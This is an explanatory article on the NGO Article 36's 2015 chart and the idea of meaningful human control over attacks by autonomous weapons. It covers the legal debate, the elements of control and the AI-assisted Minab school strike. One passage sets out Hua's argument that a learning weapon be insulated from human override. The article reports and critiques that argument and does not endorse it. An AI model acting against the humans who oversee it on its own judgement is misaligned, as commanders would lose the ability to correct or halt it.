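# "Killing by Machine" (2015): the NGO Article 36 on meaningful human control over attacks

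## What the document is and where its central phrase came from

"Killing by Machine: Key Issues for Understanding Meaningful Human Control" is a fold-out chart that the British organisation Article 36 produced in April 2015 for diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. Once a person activates them, such weapons select and strike targets based on sensor data, without further human action. The chart is about the role people should keep in using these weapons. Article 36 calls this role meaningful human control, which means control that is substantial rather than a formality.

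Laura Boillot of Article 36 announced the chart on Monday 13 April 2015, at the end of the organisation's statement to the opening debate, and said copies were available at the back of the room and online. Her statement appears in Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), a collection of the organisation's statements to the meeting that week. Her colleague Thomas Nash was to hand out the chart at a lunchtime briefing the same day, according to the programme of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. The other speakers on the programme included the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had a new report to distribute. The coalition's *Campaign Delegation List* (2015) names about 40 people, including six from Article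 36, from 13 organisations in all.

The chart was advocacy material for officials with a week of talks ahead. Article 36 had used the same format in October 2013 for a chart of nine disarmament subjects, from landmines to nuclear weapons. That chart listed the concerns each subject raises, the responses so far and the civil-society groups working on it, and it already included an entry on "killer robots".

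### The meeting, the law and a confusing name

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular weapons, among them mines and air-delivered incendiary bombs. States can add protocols, which is why campaigners saw it as a suitable place for a new prohibition. The mandate for the April 2015 meeting, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was much narrower. It provided for an informal meeting of experts, lasting at most five days, "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the meeting and was to write a report under his own responsibility. It was the second such meeting; the first, in May 2014, drew delegations from 87 countries, according to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*.

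The NGO takes its name from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which obliges states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. Under the commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), this duty covers how forces use a weapon as well as the weapon itself. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that a review, properly understood, can also help inform commanders how they may lawfully use a complex technology. In Geneva in April 2015, the NGO complained of poor compliance with the duty and little transparency, and it agreed with the ICRC that autonomous weapons raise too many questions to leave to national reviews.

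International humanitarian law governs how wars are fought. According to the ICRC's summary, forces may directly target only combatants, fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. The law defines an "attack" as an act of violence against an adversary, in offence or defence, and one attack can include several separate uses of force. Commanders must judge whether each attack is lawful, which is why Article 36 chose the attack as what people must control.

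### How a minister's promise led to the phrase

Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012, a year before it began using the phrase "meaningful human control". A British assurance prompted the phrase. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A Ministry of Defence doctrine note from 2011, still in force, was hard to reconcile with this. It gave the example of a drone that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval, and that this would be "entirely legal" provided that the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles. It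 acknowledged that distinguishing lawful from unlawful targets and weighing civilian harm would be particularly hard for a machine, and that testing the software would be slow and extremely expensive.

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013), a paper on British policy, compares the two texts. The NGO welcomed the minister's promise but asked what it ruled out. It pointed out that nobody envisages a weapon for which humans set no parameters at all, so if setting parameters is enough to count as human control, the armed drone in the doctrine note is also under human control and the promise excludes nothing. The NGO therefore asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to explain what that meant. Its own initial list of requirements was adequate information, a positive action by the operator to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome.

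The April paper changes the approach by placing the ban on robots within a positive duty that falls on people and applies to every weapon, old or new. Weapons that make the duty impossible to meet should then be prohibited. A ban on robots alone would require its drafters to define a technology that hardly existed in 2013. The NGO published the paper around the time it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on 23 April, and it immediately began using the phrase with the press. Nash told IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* that unless the government explained what it meant by human control, the country risked "sleepwalking into an acceptance of fully autonomous weapons".

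By November 2013 the NGO was addressing all of the treaty's member states and had recast its demand as a question. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for CCW delegates, asks "what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks" when forces operate such weapons. The NGO wanted states to begin their answers with the weapons they already had, some of which pick their own targets within a set area. If a government could not explain how its people controlled those, it would have little basis for vouching for future ones.

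Article 36 repeated the demand, now in legal form, in the revised memorandum it issued for the first expert meeting in May 2014. It said states should make meaningful human control over individual attacks an explicit requirement of international law and prohibit weapons that operate without it. The NGO became more flexible about wording, accepting "sufficient" or "appropriate" as alternatives and listing several other terms in use for the same or similar ideas. It kept its position on substance and set out three points for states to accept before discussing details: people have to be in control, their control has to be "meaningful not formulaic", and it has to extend to each individual attack. Early in 2015, a few months before the chart, Article 36 gave its shortest definition so far, which required people to make the legal decisions themselves and engage in "deliberative moral reasoning"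 for each attack.

Article 36 (2016), in a background paper by its managing partner Richard Moyes, claims to have coined the whole phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The NGO has an interest in taking the credit, but the claim looks sound. The April 2013 paper is early, and CNAS (2015), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank with no stake in the credit, attributed "meaningful human control" to proponents of a ban, though without naming one. Human control was an older idea, which Lord Astor had promised weeks before the April 2013 paper, and the NGO added "meaningful" and "over individual attacks".

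Others most readily dropped the phrase's last three words, "over individual attacks". The full title of *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, includes the question of how "Meaningful Human Control" might move the discussion forward, but doesn't mention attacks. Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Moyes conceded in a joint briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), that other actors used the term differently, some of them perhaps for control over a technology in general. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) later applied the phrase outside the military field, to automated vehicles and to software that screens job applicants. In the theory it builds on, a system is under such control if it responds to the relevant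 human moral reasons and if its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who properly understands it. That is a respectable theory of responsibility, but it has no counterpart to the individual attack, which mattered as much to the NGO as human control did.

### The two premises

The phrase rests on two premises. The first is that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who merely presses a button when a computer gives the signal is not in meaningful control. Moyes listed both in 2016, but they had already appeared, more vividly, in the memorandum of November 2013. In it, the NGO imagined a weapon that could "roam at will, killing people without reporting back to a human operator", and doubted that any state would defend it. It also imagined an operator who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, knowing nothing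 else about what is happening. In March 2015, three weeks before the chart, Article 36 (2015) told British members of parliament that control has to be more than a person pressing a button "when instructed by a computer".

The first premise is a claim about what people will accept, and in April 2015 the NGO had some evidence for it. At the end of the week, it told the meeting that it had not heard any state argue for weapons without human control. But a government can accept this premise without giving anything up, because somebody builds, programs and launches every weapon. The British doctrine note shows how far a ministry could go while its minister promised human control in every case. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second premise.

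That premise challenges the way military writers and engineers often describe weapons, by whether a person is "in the loop", meaning the process cannot continue until that person acts, or "on the loop", meaning the person watches and can step in. The operator with the light and the button is in the loop, because nothing happens until he presses the button and he could refuse. But he has no basis for deciding whether to refuse, because he does not know what the light stands for, what the target is or who is near it. If the example is convincing (and it is hard to see how anyone could call his control adequate), then control depends partly on knowledge, and showing that a person was involved at some point is not enough.

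The two examples mark the ends of a range but don't show where between them control becomes meaningful. Moyes acknowledged this, writing that the word "meaningful" serves mainly to signal that the necessary form of control still needs defining, and that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would leave the same question open. He preferred "meaningful" because it is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on the context, and because it suggests human meaning rather than something administrative or technical. His defence is fair, though limited. The lack of a definition also helps explain the phrase's success, since governments can endorse it without much risk.

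The NGO did not intend the openness as a concession. On 13 April 2015 it told delegates that fully autonomous weapons are those that "do not allow meaningful human control", and concluded that states should prohibit them. Under that definition, the ban follows directly from the standard, so the dispute is entirely about how much human control counts as meaningful. Two days later, after hearing how delegations had been treating the phrase, the NGO told them that it certainly did not see the concept as a framework for developing such weapons. It added that whether one finds the concept useful probably depends on whether one wants to develop them.

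### What control has to cover

The chart defines human control as covering "when, where and how weapons are used", as well as the choice of target, whether a person or an object, and the weapons' effects. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic quoted this definition a year later in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a memorandum for the next CCW meeting.

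In the same memorandum, Human Rights Watch discusses several weapons that treaties already ban, and these show why the list needs all of its parts. A soldier who lays an antipersonnel mine chooses where it goes, but not when it explodes or who steps on it. Someone who uses a biological or chemical weapon chooses the moment and the first target, but can't control the effects, which can spread over distance and time to people nobody meant to harm. Biological and chemical weapons would therefore satisfy a definition that mentioned only the decision to fire.

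Most of the wording goes back to the memorandum of May 2014, which opens by describing an existing expectation that people control "when, where and how weapons are used", and their effects. The chart's version adds the target. This matters particularly for autonomous weapons, because their users leave the choice of target to sensors and software. Human Rights Watch introduced the quotation as an explanation of control over the "critical functions", the standard diplomatic term for selecting and engaging a target. Article 36's list is broader. A commander could personally approve every target and still fail to control the weapon's effects, by using a warhead whose blast reaches well beyond the target.

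The definition covers what people must control, but not what they need in order to control it. The NGO's briefing papers of 2013, 2014 and 2016 cover those needs, and the wording of the elements of control comes from those papers rather than from the chart.

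## The three elements of control, tested on real weapons

At its simplest, Article 36's account of control has three elements: predictable technology, information about the context of use, and human judgement and action in time to affect the outcome. The elements depend on one another, and it is easiest to see what each contributes when it is missing.

In Article 36's background paper of April 2016, Richard Moyes calls a technology predictable if people can expect it to respond in certain ways. Without predictability, a commander could know the position of every vehicle in a valley and still not know which one the weapon will hit. Moyes says predictability depends mainly on how a weapon interacts with the place where it operates. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* makes the same point, stating that all autonomous systems are unpredictable to some degree because their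 environment triggers them. A missile that homes in on hot engines works the same way over a tank column in the desert and over a road on market day, but its user can foresee the result only in the desert.

Contextual information is therefore part of what makes a weapon predictable. It describes the surroundings, especially which civilians and civilian objects are there. Without this information, the weapon may work perfectly, but the person who fires it can't judge whether the attack is lawful, and is no better off than the operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. The information also goes out of date, so a survey of a village at dawn may be useless by the time the school day starts.

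That is why the judgement has to be timely. Someone must weigh the information, decide, and activate the weapon "while the contextual information they are acting upon is still relevant", as Roff and Moyes put it in their joint paper. Otherwise an attack could go ahead on a decision made a week earlier, even if the commander had a dependable weapon and an excellent map.

### What Moyes added in 2016

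Moyes extended all three elements. He wanted technology to be reliable and transparent as well as predictable. A reliable weapon seldom fails, and when it does, it avoids causing the outcomes its users most want to prevent. An Indian weapon may have fallen short of this during the fighting with Pakistan in 2025. According to *Kirana Hills Strike* (Sharma, 2026), General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said that a loitering munition, a drone that circles in search of a target and then dives onto it, may have run out of fuel while looking for radars and hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills by accident. If so, how the weapon ended its search mattered as much as how it chose targets. Transparency means that users can understand how a weapon works, and Roff and Moyes specify that designers should have practical users in mind, not ideal ones in a laboratory.

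In addition to information about the context, Moyes listed information about the outcomes the commander wants and wants to avoid, and about the weapon itself. Users need to know its target profile, meaning the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target. They also need to know its effects, since a heavy explosive with a wide blast creates dangers that a narrow projectile does not. He expanded timely judgement to include the possibility of intervening after launch, which may be necessary for weapons that operate over longer periods. He also listed accountability as a fourth element, which extends beyond the commander to the people who produce and maintain the technology and those who supply the information. The NGO's original list of 2013 had already included accountability and information about the mission's objectives.

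Accountability fits awkwardly on the list because it takes effect after an attack and can't help anyone direct it. Roff and Moyes reasonably answer that people who expect to face consequences will behave differently beforehand. Their treatment of intervention is harder to defend. They accept intervention by "another system, process, or human" and allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off that works in picoseconds may be well engineered, but no person can exercise judgment in that time. Roff and Moyes still require a person to start the weapon, but their wording would let a designer use a second machine to meet part of a requirement for human control.

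### Sensor-fused munitions and Brimstone

Article 36's May 2014 memorandum uses two existing weapons as examples. One is the sensor-fused munition, a type that includes the American CBU-105 bomb and the SMArt 155 and BONUS artillery shells. A commander chooses an area and fires the munition into it, but has no further control after launch. The munition's sensors search for an object that fits set parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. When they find the first match, the munition detonates and drives a projectile into the object.

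In a narrow sense this is highly predictable. But tractors, lorries and school buses have warm engines too, and the NGO warned that the munition might identify them as valid targets. It added that neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects match the profiles, or how they had tested for this. A commander who knows the context, including that a school bus is in the area, but not the profile may therefore not know whether the weapon will attack the bus. This is a good argument for Moyes's later insistence on information about the technology. The NGO cited no case of such a munition hitting a bus, and manufacturers may know more than they have published, so the example is stronger evidence of a gap in public knowledge than of a defect in the weapon.

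Nobody can intervene after launch, so people must make all the judgements beforehand. This is tolerable only if the munition searches a small area for a short time. If the commander also looked at the area shortly before firing, little can change before the search ends. A weapon that searched for longer would need a way to abort the attack.

The memorandum's other example is Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that searches with radar. It compares each radar return with a target signature in its memory, rejects those that don't match, and keeps searching until it finds a target or destroys itself. Its users can program it to start searching only at a certain point, or to accept targets only inside a designated box. Despite these limits, the missile's ability to select targets was judged "ill-suited to contemporary operations", especially in Afghanistan, according to the Peace Research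 Institute Oslo, which the NGO quotes. The rules of engagement there required a person to monitor each engagement until the missile hit. This was followed by further mechanisms for human oversight of the final choice.

The missile had not deteriorated, but an anti-tank missile that chooses its own targets suits a battlefield where most large vehicles belong to an army, which was not the case in Afghanistan. Article 36 heard the story second-hand, but it is the best evidence in the NGO's papers that a weapon's predictability depends on its surroundings as well as its design, because the restriction came from military practice rather than from campaigners.

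### Longer, wider, broader, busier

On 15 April 2015, two days after announcing the chart, Article 36 told delegates in Geneva that users of a weapon that finds its own targets have less control over its effects if it operates for longer, covers a wider area, has a broader target profile (the NGO's term was "proxy indicators"), or operates where more people and objects match that profile.

An example with invented figures shows how these factors combine. Suppose that each square kilometre contains two civilian vehicles that match the weapon's profile, and that one more arrives in each square kilometre every hour. If the weapon searches an area of A square kilometres for t hours, it meets an average of A × (2 + t) matching civilian vehicles.

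| Invented example | Brief search | Long search |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.1 km² | 50 km² |
| Duration | 1 minute | 6 hours |
| Matching civilian vehicles at launch | 0.2 | 100 |
| Arrivals during the search | about 0.002 | 300 |
| Total | about 0.2 | 400 |

The long search meets about 2,000 times as many vehicles as the brief one. Area accounts for a factor of 500 and time for a factor of only about four, but time also limits what a commander can know before launch. With good enough surveillance, the commander could in principle find all 100 vehicles present at launch, but not the 300 that arrive later. Even in the brief search, there is roughly an 18 per cent chance that at least one vehicle is inside the area if their positions are random, but a person can check a tenth of a square kilometre just before firing.

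A broader profile and busier surroundings both raise the density of matching objects. If the profile matches twice the share of civilian vehicles, and twice as many vehicles arrive each hour, the long search encounters 800 matching civilian vehicles.

The obvious reply to the NGO is that better sensors would lower the density of false matches. Sensors that eliminated 99 per cent of them would cut the long search's total from 400 to 4, which is a real gain but still 20 times the figure for the brief search with the old sensors. The NGO had already warned in its 2014 memorandum that claims of greater sophistication could lead armed forces to let weapons operate over ever wider areas for longer periods. Improvements in accuracy would then lead to more independence for the weapons instead of greater safety.

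The figures count encounters rather than deaths, and they are comparable. Moyes noted that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land, so a single limit in square kilometres would make little sense for all environments. He also acknowledged that each element needs a test of what is sufficient, but did not propose one.

### How the CNAS primer divides control

A month before the chart appeared, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) proposed three components of their own in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a CNAS primer. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Proper design, testing and training must give them effective control over the weapon.

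The primer's elements largely overlap with the NGO's, but the primer adds training, which is not in Moyes's list, and drops the possibility of intervention. According to Horowitz and Scharre, requirements to abort or retarget a weapon after launch "lack feasibility and precedent in warfare"; a stone, for example, can't be called back once it has left the sling.

This stems from a disagreement about existing practice. Horowitz and Scharre describe a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range, with seconds to decide and only sensors and computers for information. They also point to the 30 or more countries with supervised defensive systems that shoot at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. They think people have meaningful control in these cases, and they argue that a definition excluding weapons in uncontroversial use would be impractical. Article 36 also started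 from existing weapons, but it wanted governments to demonstrate control over them. Horowitz and Scharre are probably right about what states are likely to accept. But if nobody outside has seen the tests, a long period without controversy is little evidence that a munition can distinguish a tank from a tractor.

They also differ over who needs to know what. The primer lets an operator rely on other people's decisions without having the whole picture, as long as this does not become "blind trust". Moyes accepts that many people and systems supply the information, but he requires that knowledge of the intended outcome, the weapon and the context come together at some point in an informed judgement. His standard is harder for a large organisation to meet.

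The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* divides control differently, into controls on the weapon's parameters, on its environment, and on the interaction between human and machine. Controls on parameters include limits on targets, duration and area, while controls on the environment include limits on the presence of civilians. An advantage of this scheme is that planners can set many of the limits before anyone has to exercise judgement under pressure.

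### Whether people can supply the judgement

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that people can exercise such judgement at all once weapons rely heavily on AI. She argued this in August 2018 in *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a post on the ICRC's blog that does not represent the organisation's position. Schwarz considers the NGO's elements a useful guide, but thinks the technology itself may prevent people from meeting them.

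Her objection is partly psychological. People who work with computers tend to think fast and automatically, and often fail to look for evidence against the computer's solution. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it affects people formally in charge of reviewing the machine's decisions. Schwarz adds that AI systems take in only what data can represent. A system can learn to label a chair or a cat, but friendship and enmity are much harder, and operators may be unable to see how it reached its result. Speed makes these problems worse, and militaries want autonomous systems largely because they are fast. Naval defences such as Phalanx already detect, evaluate and respond to a threat within seconds. On this view, adding a person to the process may not restore control, because the interface erodes the judgement that the person is there to provide.

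Schwarz draws on *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, which Noel Sharkey wrote as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Sharkey cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who had to approve them became significantly less accurate. He also blames the pressure of having to veto quickly for the incidents in the Iraq war in which the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

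Sharkey ranks human control in five levels. At the best level, a person deliberates about the target before starting an attack. At the next, a person chooses from a list of targets that a computer suggests, which Sharkey would accept only if the person has the time and attention to consider each one properly. He rejects the other three levels, where a person approves a single recommendation, has a short time to veto it, or plays no part. He rejects approval even though the attack cannot proceed without the person's consent, and his reason for doing so gives experimental support to the NGO's premise that pressing a button on a computer's instruction is not enough.

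To guard against these failures, Sharkey sets five conditions. Commanders should be fully aware of the target area when they start an attack. They should also be able to notice and react to changes since the planning stage, take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely incidental harm, and be able to stop the attack quickly.

These conditions closely follow an ICRAC statement of May 2014, which Horowitz and Scharre had already criticised as unrealistic because soldiers have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since at least the catapult. They preferred the NGO's requirement of "adequate" information. Soldiers firing an ordinary artillery shell have neither full awareness of the target area nor the power to abort the attack, so the criticism is valid for those two requirements. But it doesn't affect the conditions on active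 thinking and time, which the psychological research supports best.

Schwarz concedes that training and experience might overcome automation bias, but she fears that AI will prevent operators from accurately understanding how the system works. The evidence against hurried approval is stronger than the evidence for her general pessimism. Sharkey relies on much of the same research and still believes people can exercise control if they have time to deliberate.

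### Maven and the school at Minab

The war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a hard case for the three elements, because people are said to have made the decisions. According to O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Maven Smart System helped in strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven is command and intelligence software that runs on technology from the American company Palantir. It recommends targets but does not attack them, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* treats such systems as a distinct problem that needs additional rules, including one to stop them from becoming the primary basis for life-and-death decisions.

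Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target, which makes meaningful human control increasingly difficult. He may be right, but the strike rate does not prove it, because the rate is compatible both with careful review and with people approving whatever appears on the screen. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets one after another would have had about 86 seconds for each. A hundred teams working in parallel would have had almost two and a half hours per target, and planners could have studied fixed sites long before the war.

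A strike on a girls' primary school in Minab on the first day killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, but officials familiar with them had spoken to Bloomberg. Chennamkulath (2026) summarised Bloomberg's account in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Years before the attack, satellite images showed a playground, as well as walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the compound. Some analysts noticed, but nobody updated the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists stale satellite imagery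 among the investigators' findings.

All of this can happen without a malfunction, since software that accurately turns a false record into a recommendation can be both predictable and reliable. The contextual information had been out of date for years, and the people who had better information did not make the decision, so the knowledge was never combined in the way Moyes requires. Whether Maven's users could see how old the record was is a separate question, about transparency.

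The retired American general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If he is right, someone took the action that the third element requires, but the information they acted on did not meet the second. Whether that person also exercised judgement depends on how much time they had and what they could check, which the Pentagon has not disclosed.

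Such mistakes are older than AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this type of error if it only copies existing military tasks. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. One such feature would be a warning when nobody has checked a site's record for years.

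## Why control over each attack, and the objections

A commander could have a predictable weapon, good information and time to think, and use them all just once, on the first morning of an operation that the weapon then continued alone for a month. The NGO Article 36 wanted to rule this out, which is why its demand ends with the words "over individual attacks". It defended those words in its statements in Geneva in April 2015, and more fully in Moyes's background paper of April 2016. The argument has five steps:

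1. The law of war addresses people, and machines do not apply it.
2. The law requires people to make certain judgements about each attack.
3. An attack must therefore have limits in time and space.
4. Autonomous weapons tempt armed forces to call larger and larger operations a single attack.
5. States should therefore require human control explicitly, for every individual attack.

### Machines do not apply the law

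On 13 April 2015 Article 36 warned delegates against legal discussions that "forget that the law is a human framework, addressed to humans". Moyes thinks it is confused to ask whether an autonomous weapon could follow the law, as diplomats and experts often do. A weapon programmed to strike heat patterns common to armoured fighting vehicles may produce results like those of a soldier who obeys the rules, but it is only carrying out a process. A commander has to anticipate that process when judging whether the planned attack is lawful. Article 36's 2016 paper quotes the law professor Marco Sassòli, who told an ICRC meeting in 2014 that "only human beings are addressees of international humanitarian law". The argument therefore doesn't depend on machines remaining bad at telling soldiers from civilians.

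A post on the ICRC's blog accepts that machines do not make decisions, but concludes that nobody necessarily has to be in or on the loop. The post, which grew out of a round table in Melbourne in March 2018 and does not represent the ICRC's position, argues that an autonomous weapon only carries out decisions that people wrote into its software. Choosing such a weapon over an ordinary one means choosing a decision process that people specified earlier over a decision that someone makes at the time. On this view, programming is itself a form of human control.

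Programmers exercise a kind of control, but a programmer working years earlier can't know whether the lorries on a particular road this afternoon are carrying soldiers or refugees. The post concedes that operators might end up making only "broader, more policy-like decisions" while software deals with individual targets, which is the outcome the NGO wants to prevent. The real disagreement is over whether the law allows such general decisions. In the comments, a reader asked how programmers could still control a weapon that went on learning. The reply was that developers would have to restrict in advance what the weapon could learn, but it left open whether each new behaviour would need a fresh legal review.

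### Each attack needs its own judgement

Moyes relies on three articles of Additional Protocol I. Under Article 51, an attack not directed at a specific military objective is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, choose weapons and methods carefully, and refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Because these rules depend on circumstances, Moyes concludes that a person must make a legal judgement about each attack on a specific objective at a specific time. Programming that judgement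 in advance would abandon the law's case-by-case approach.

Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, disagrees. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), he goes through Article 57 clause by clause and finds no requirement of human judgement in selecting and attacking targets. He argues that the article requires an analysis, and that machines may one day perform it as well as people or better. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that existing treaties "do not seek to enhance 'human control' as such". Germany and Greece held that the law does require a degree of human control, and Jensen infers from the disagreement that no such rule binds states.

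Jensen's reading of the text is the weaker part of his case, because Article 57 does specify who has the duty. He insists that "those who plan or decide" includes commanders at every level, to answer the worry that nobody would be accountable. These people must then judge something, though he could reply that they need only judge whether the weapon will carry out the analysis properly. The treaty does not expressly exclude this, but the NGO's reading fits better with the words about circumstances at the time. His point about the disagreement among states is harder to answer. In 2019 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts called human judgement "essential" to ensuring that the use of these weapons complies with the law, but a government could endorse that and still hold that people exercise the judgement when they design the weapon.

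Jensen also borrows a case from the scholar Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot bombs a target in poor visibility, relying on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system, without gathering intelligence or analysing the law. This is ordinary practice, but in Ekelhof's example a targeting cell that included a lawyer had reviewed the target before the mission, so somebody had judged this attack. The case is a good argument against expecting the person who fires to make every judgement, but Article 36 doesn't demand that.

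The ICRC largely sides with the NGO. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025, reissued in March 2026 with an executive summary) holds that existing law already requires people to determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute are lawful, and that they cannot delegate this to machine processes. Two of its examples show why the circumstances matter. A civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry troops is a lawful target only while it is used that way. A soldier laying down a weapon to surrender may look, to a sensor, much like one preparing to raise a weapon and fire.

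The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC therefore reads the law as requiring the user, when activating the weapon, to assess every possible strike across the whole area and period of operation, including any reasonably foreseeable changes. It thinks users can do this only under strict limits. Its reading is influential but does not bind governments, and the paper acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law.

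### When human approval might cost lives

Even if the law does require a human judgement for each attack, the requirement might harm the civilians it is supposed to protect. In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020), the lawyer Shin-Shin Hua makes this objection about weapons that keep learning. Article 57 imposes a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians, and Hua argues that requiring human approval before each attack may hinder it. Roff and Moyes had feared that decisions made far from the battlefield would be based on poorer knowledge of it. Hua replies that a learning weapon could continuously revise the wider plan using what it finds on the ground, without the delays between levels of command.

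In Hua's main example, a weapon plans a strike on target X that would cause ten civilian casualties. A human supervisor overrides it and chooses target Y, which looks more lawful because it fits a familiar pattern. Hua concludes that the duty of care would require insulating the weapon from human control. The published article says that striking Y would cause fewer than ten casualties, which would make the supervisor right, so the argument presumably works only if striking Y would cause more than ten.

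Even with that correction, the example assumes that the weapon's forecast is accurate. A real supervisor would see only a surprising choice and could not easily tell whether it was brilliant or a malfunction, since Hua herself describes these systems as unpredictable and inscrutable. Her model is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. It could play each game to the end and learn who won, but a weapon can't rehearse an attack on a real street that way. As safeguards, Hua adopts the legal scholar Alan Schuller's test of whether a weapon's compliance with the law is reasonably predictable, and adds a duty to program it for the best compliance feasible. She also wants developers to test each weapon with different operators, because some people trust a machine too readily and others reject good choices that look odd.

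Hua also discusses an argument by Peter Margulies, another legal scholar, that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that human approval may not be feasible when a weapon has to react faster than its operator can. A good answer in the ICRC's paper is that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If a slower weapon would have let a person intervene and spare civilians, the rules may require the attacker to use it. The ICRC is stricter still about weapons whose learning changes how they work after activation. It considers them likely to be indiscriminate by nature if the user cannot reasonably anticipate their effects.

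Hua's objection still has some force. Even if tests showed that a weapon harmed fewer civilians when nobody could overrule it, the NGO's argument would count against using it without human judgement over each attack, because that argument rests on the structure of the law rather than on how well machines perform. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that existing protections should serve as a minimum, and rejects any definition that puts control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians. People could use the machine's forecast as information and still make the decision themselves, but only if they have time.

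### How much counts as one attack

If people must judge every attack, how much fighting counts as one attack matters a great deal. Armed forces plan at several levels, from single engagements (the tactical level) to operations and overall strategy. Moyes warns that if people judged legality only at the top level, they could approve a large operation for its overall benefits even though it contained many unlawful actions. A strike that killed thirty civilians to destroy one empty lorry would make little difference to the total for a victorious campaign. In April 2015 the NGO therefore told delegates that an attack must be limited enough in area and time for a commander to gather and assess the information needed to judge it.

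Attacks can still be counted in several ways. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* summarises the researcher Kwik's comparison of them. In his example, the same events amount to 13 attacks when counted by shot and 8 when counted by target. Other definitions group together bursts of fire at small groups, or all shots at targets that share a characteristic. Counting each activation of the weapon as one attack would permit extensive autonomous activity, whereas counting each shot might make autonomous weapons unusable. Kwik favours a definition between these two.

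The ICRC counts a separate attack each time a weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, even if it fires several times at once. Each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody can make the legal assessment after that. A weapon that destroys eight vehicles has therefore made eight attacks, all of which began when it was activated. Moyes would allow the eight to form a single attack if they were close enough together, but he would require a further human judgement before the machine went on to another attack. The two approaches have much the same effect for a brief search of a small area. On a long mission, the ICRC would not require a new judgement between attacks, but the user would need to have assessed every strike in advance. Because this soon becomes impossible, the ICRC wants limits on the duration, area and number of strikes, as well as a way to intervene.

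### The group of fighting vehicles

Moyes worries mainly that autonomy will stretch the meaning of "attack" until a single human judgement covers a whole operation. His example is a group of fighting vehicles. If they are in a reasonably bounded area that the commander knows about, it may be reasonable to send a weapon against all of them in one attack. If they are spread over a wider area, the commander necessarily understands less of it, and Moyes asks at what point a legal assessment stops being reasonable.

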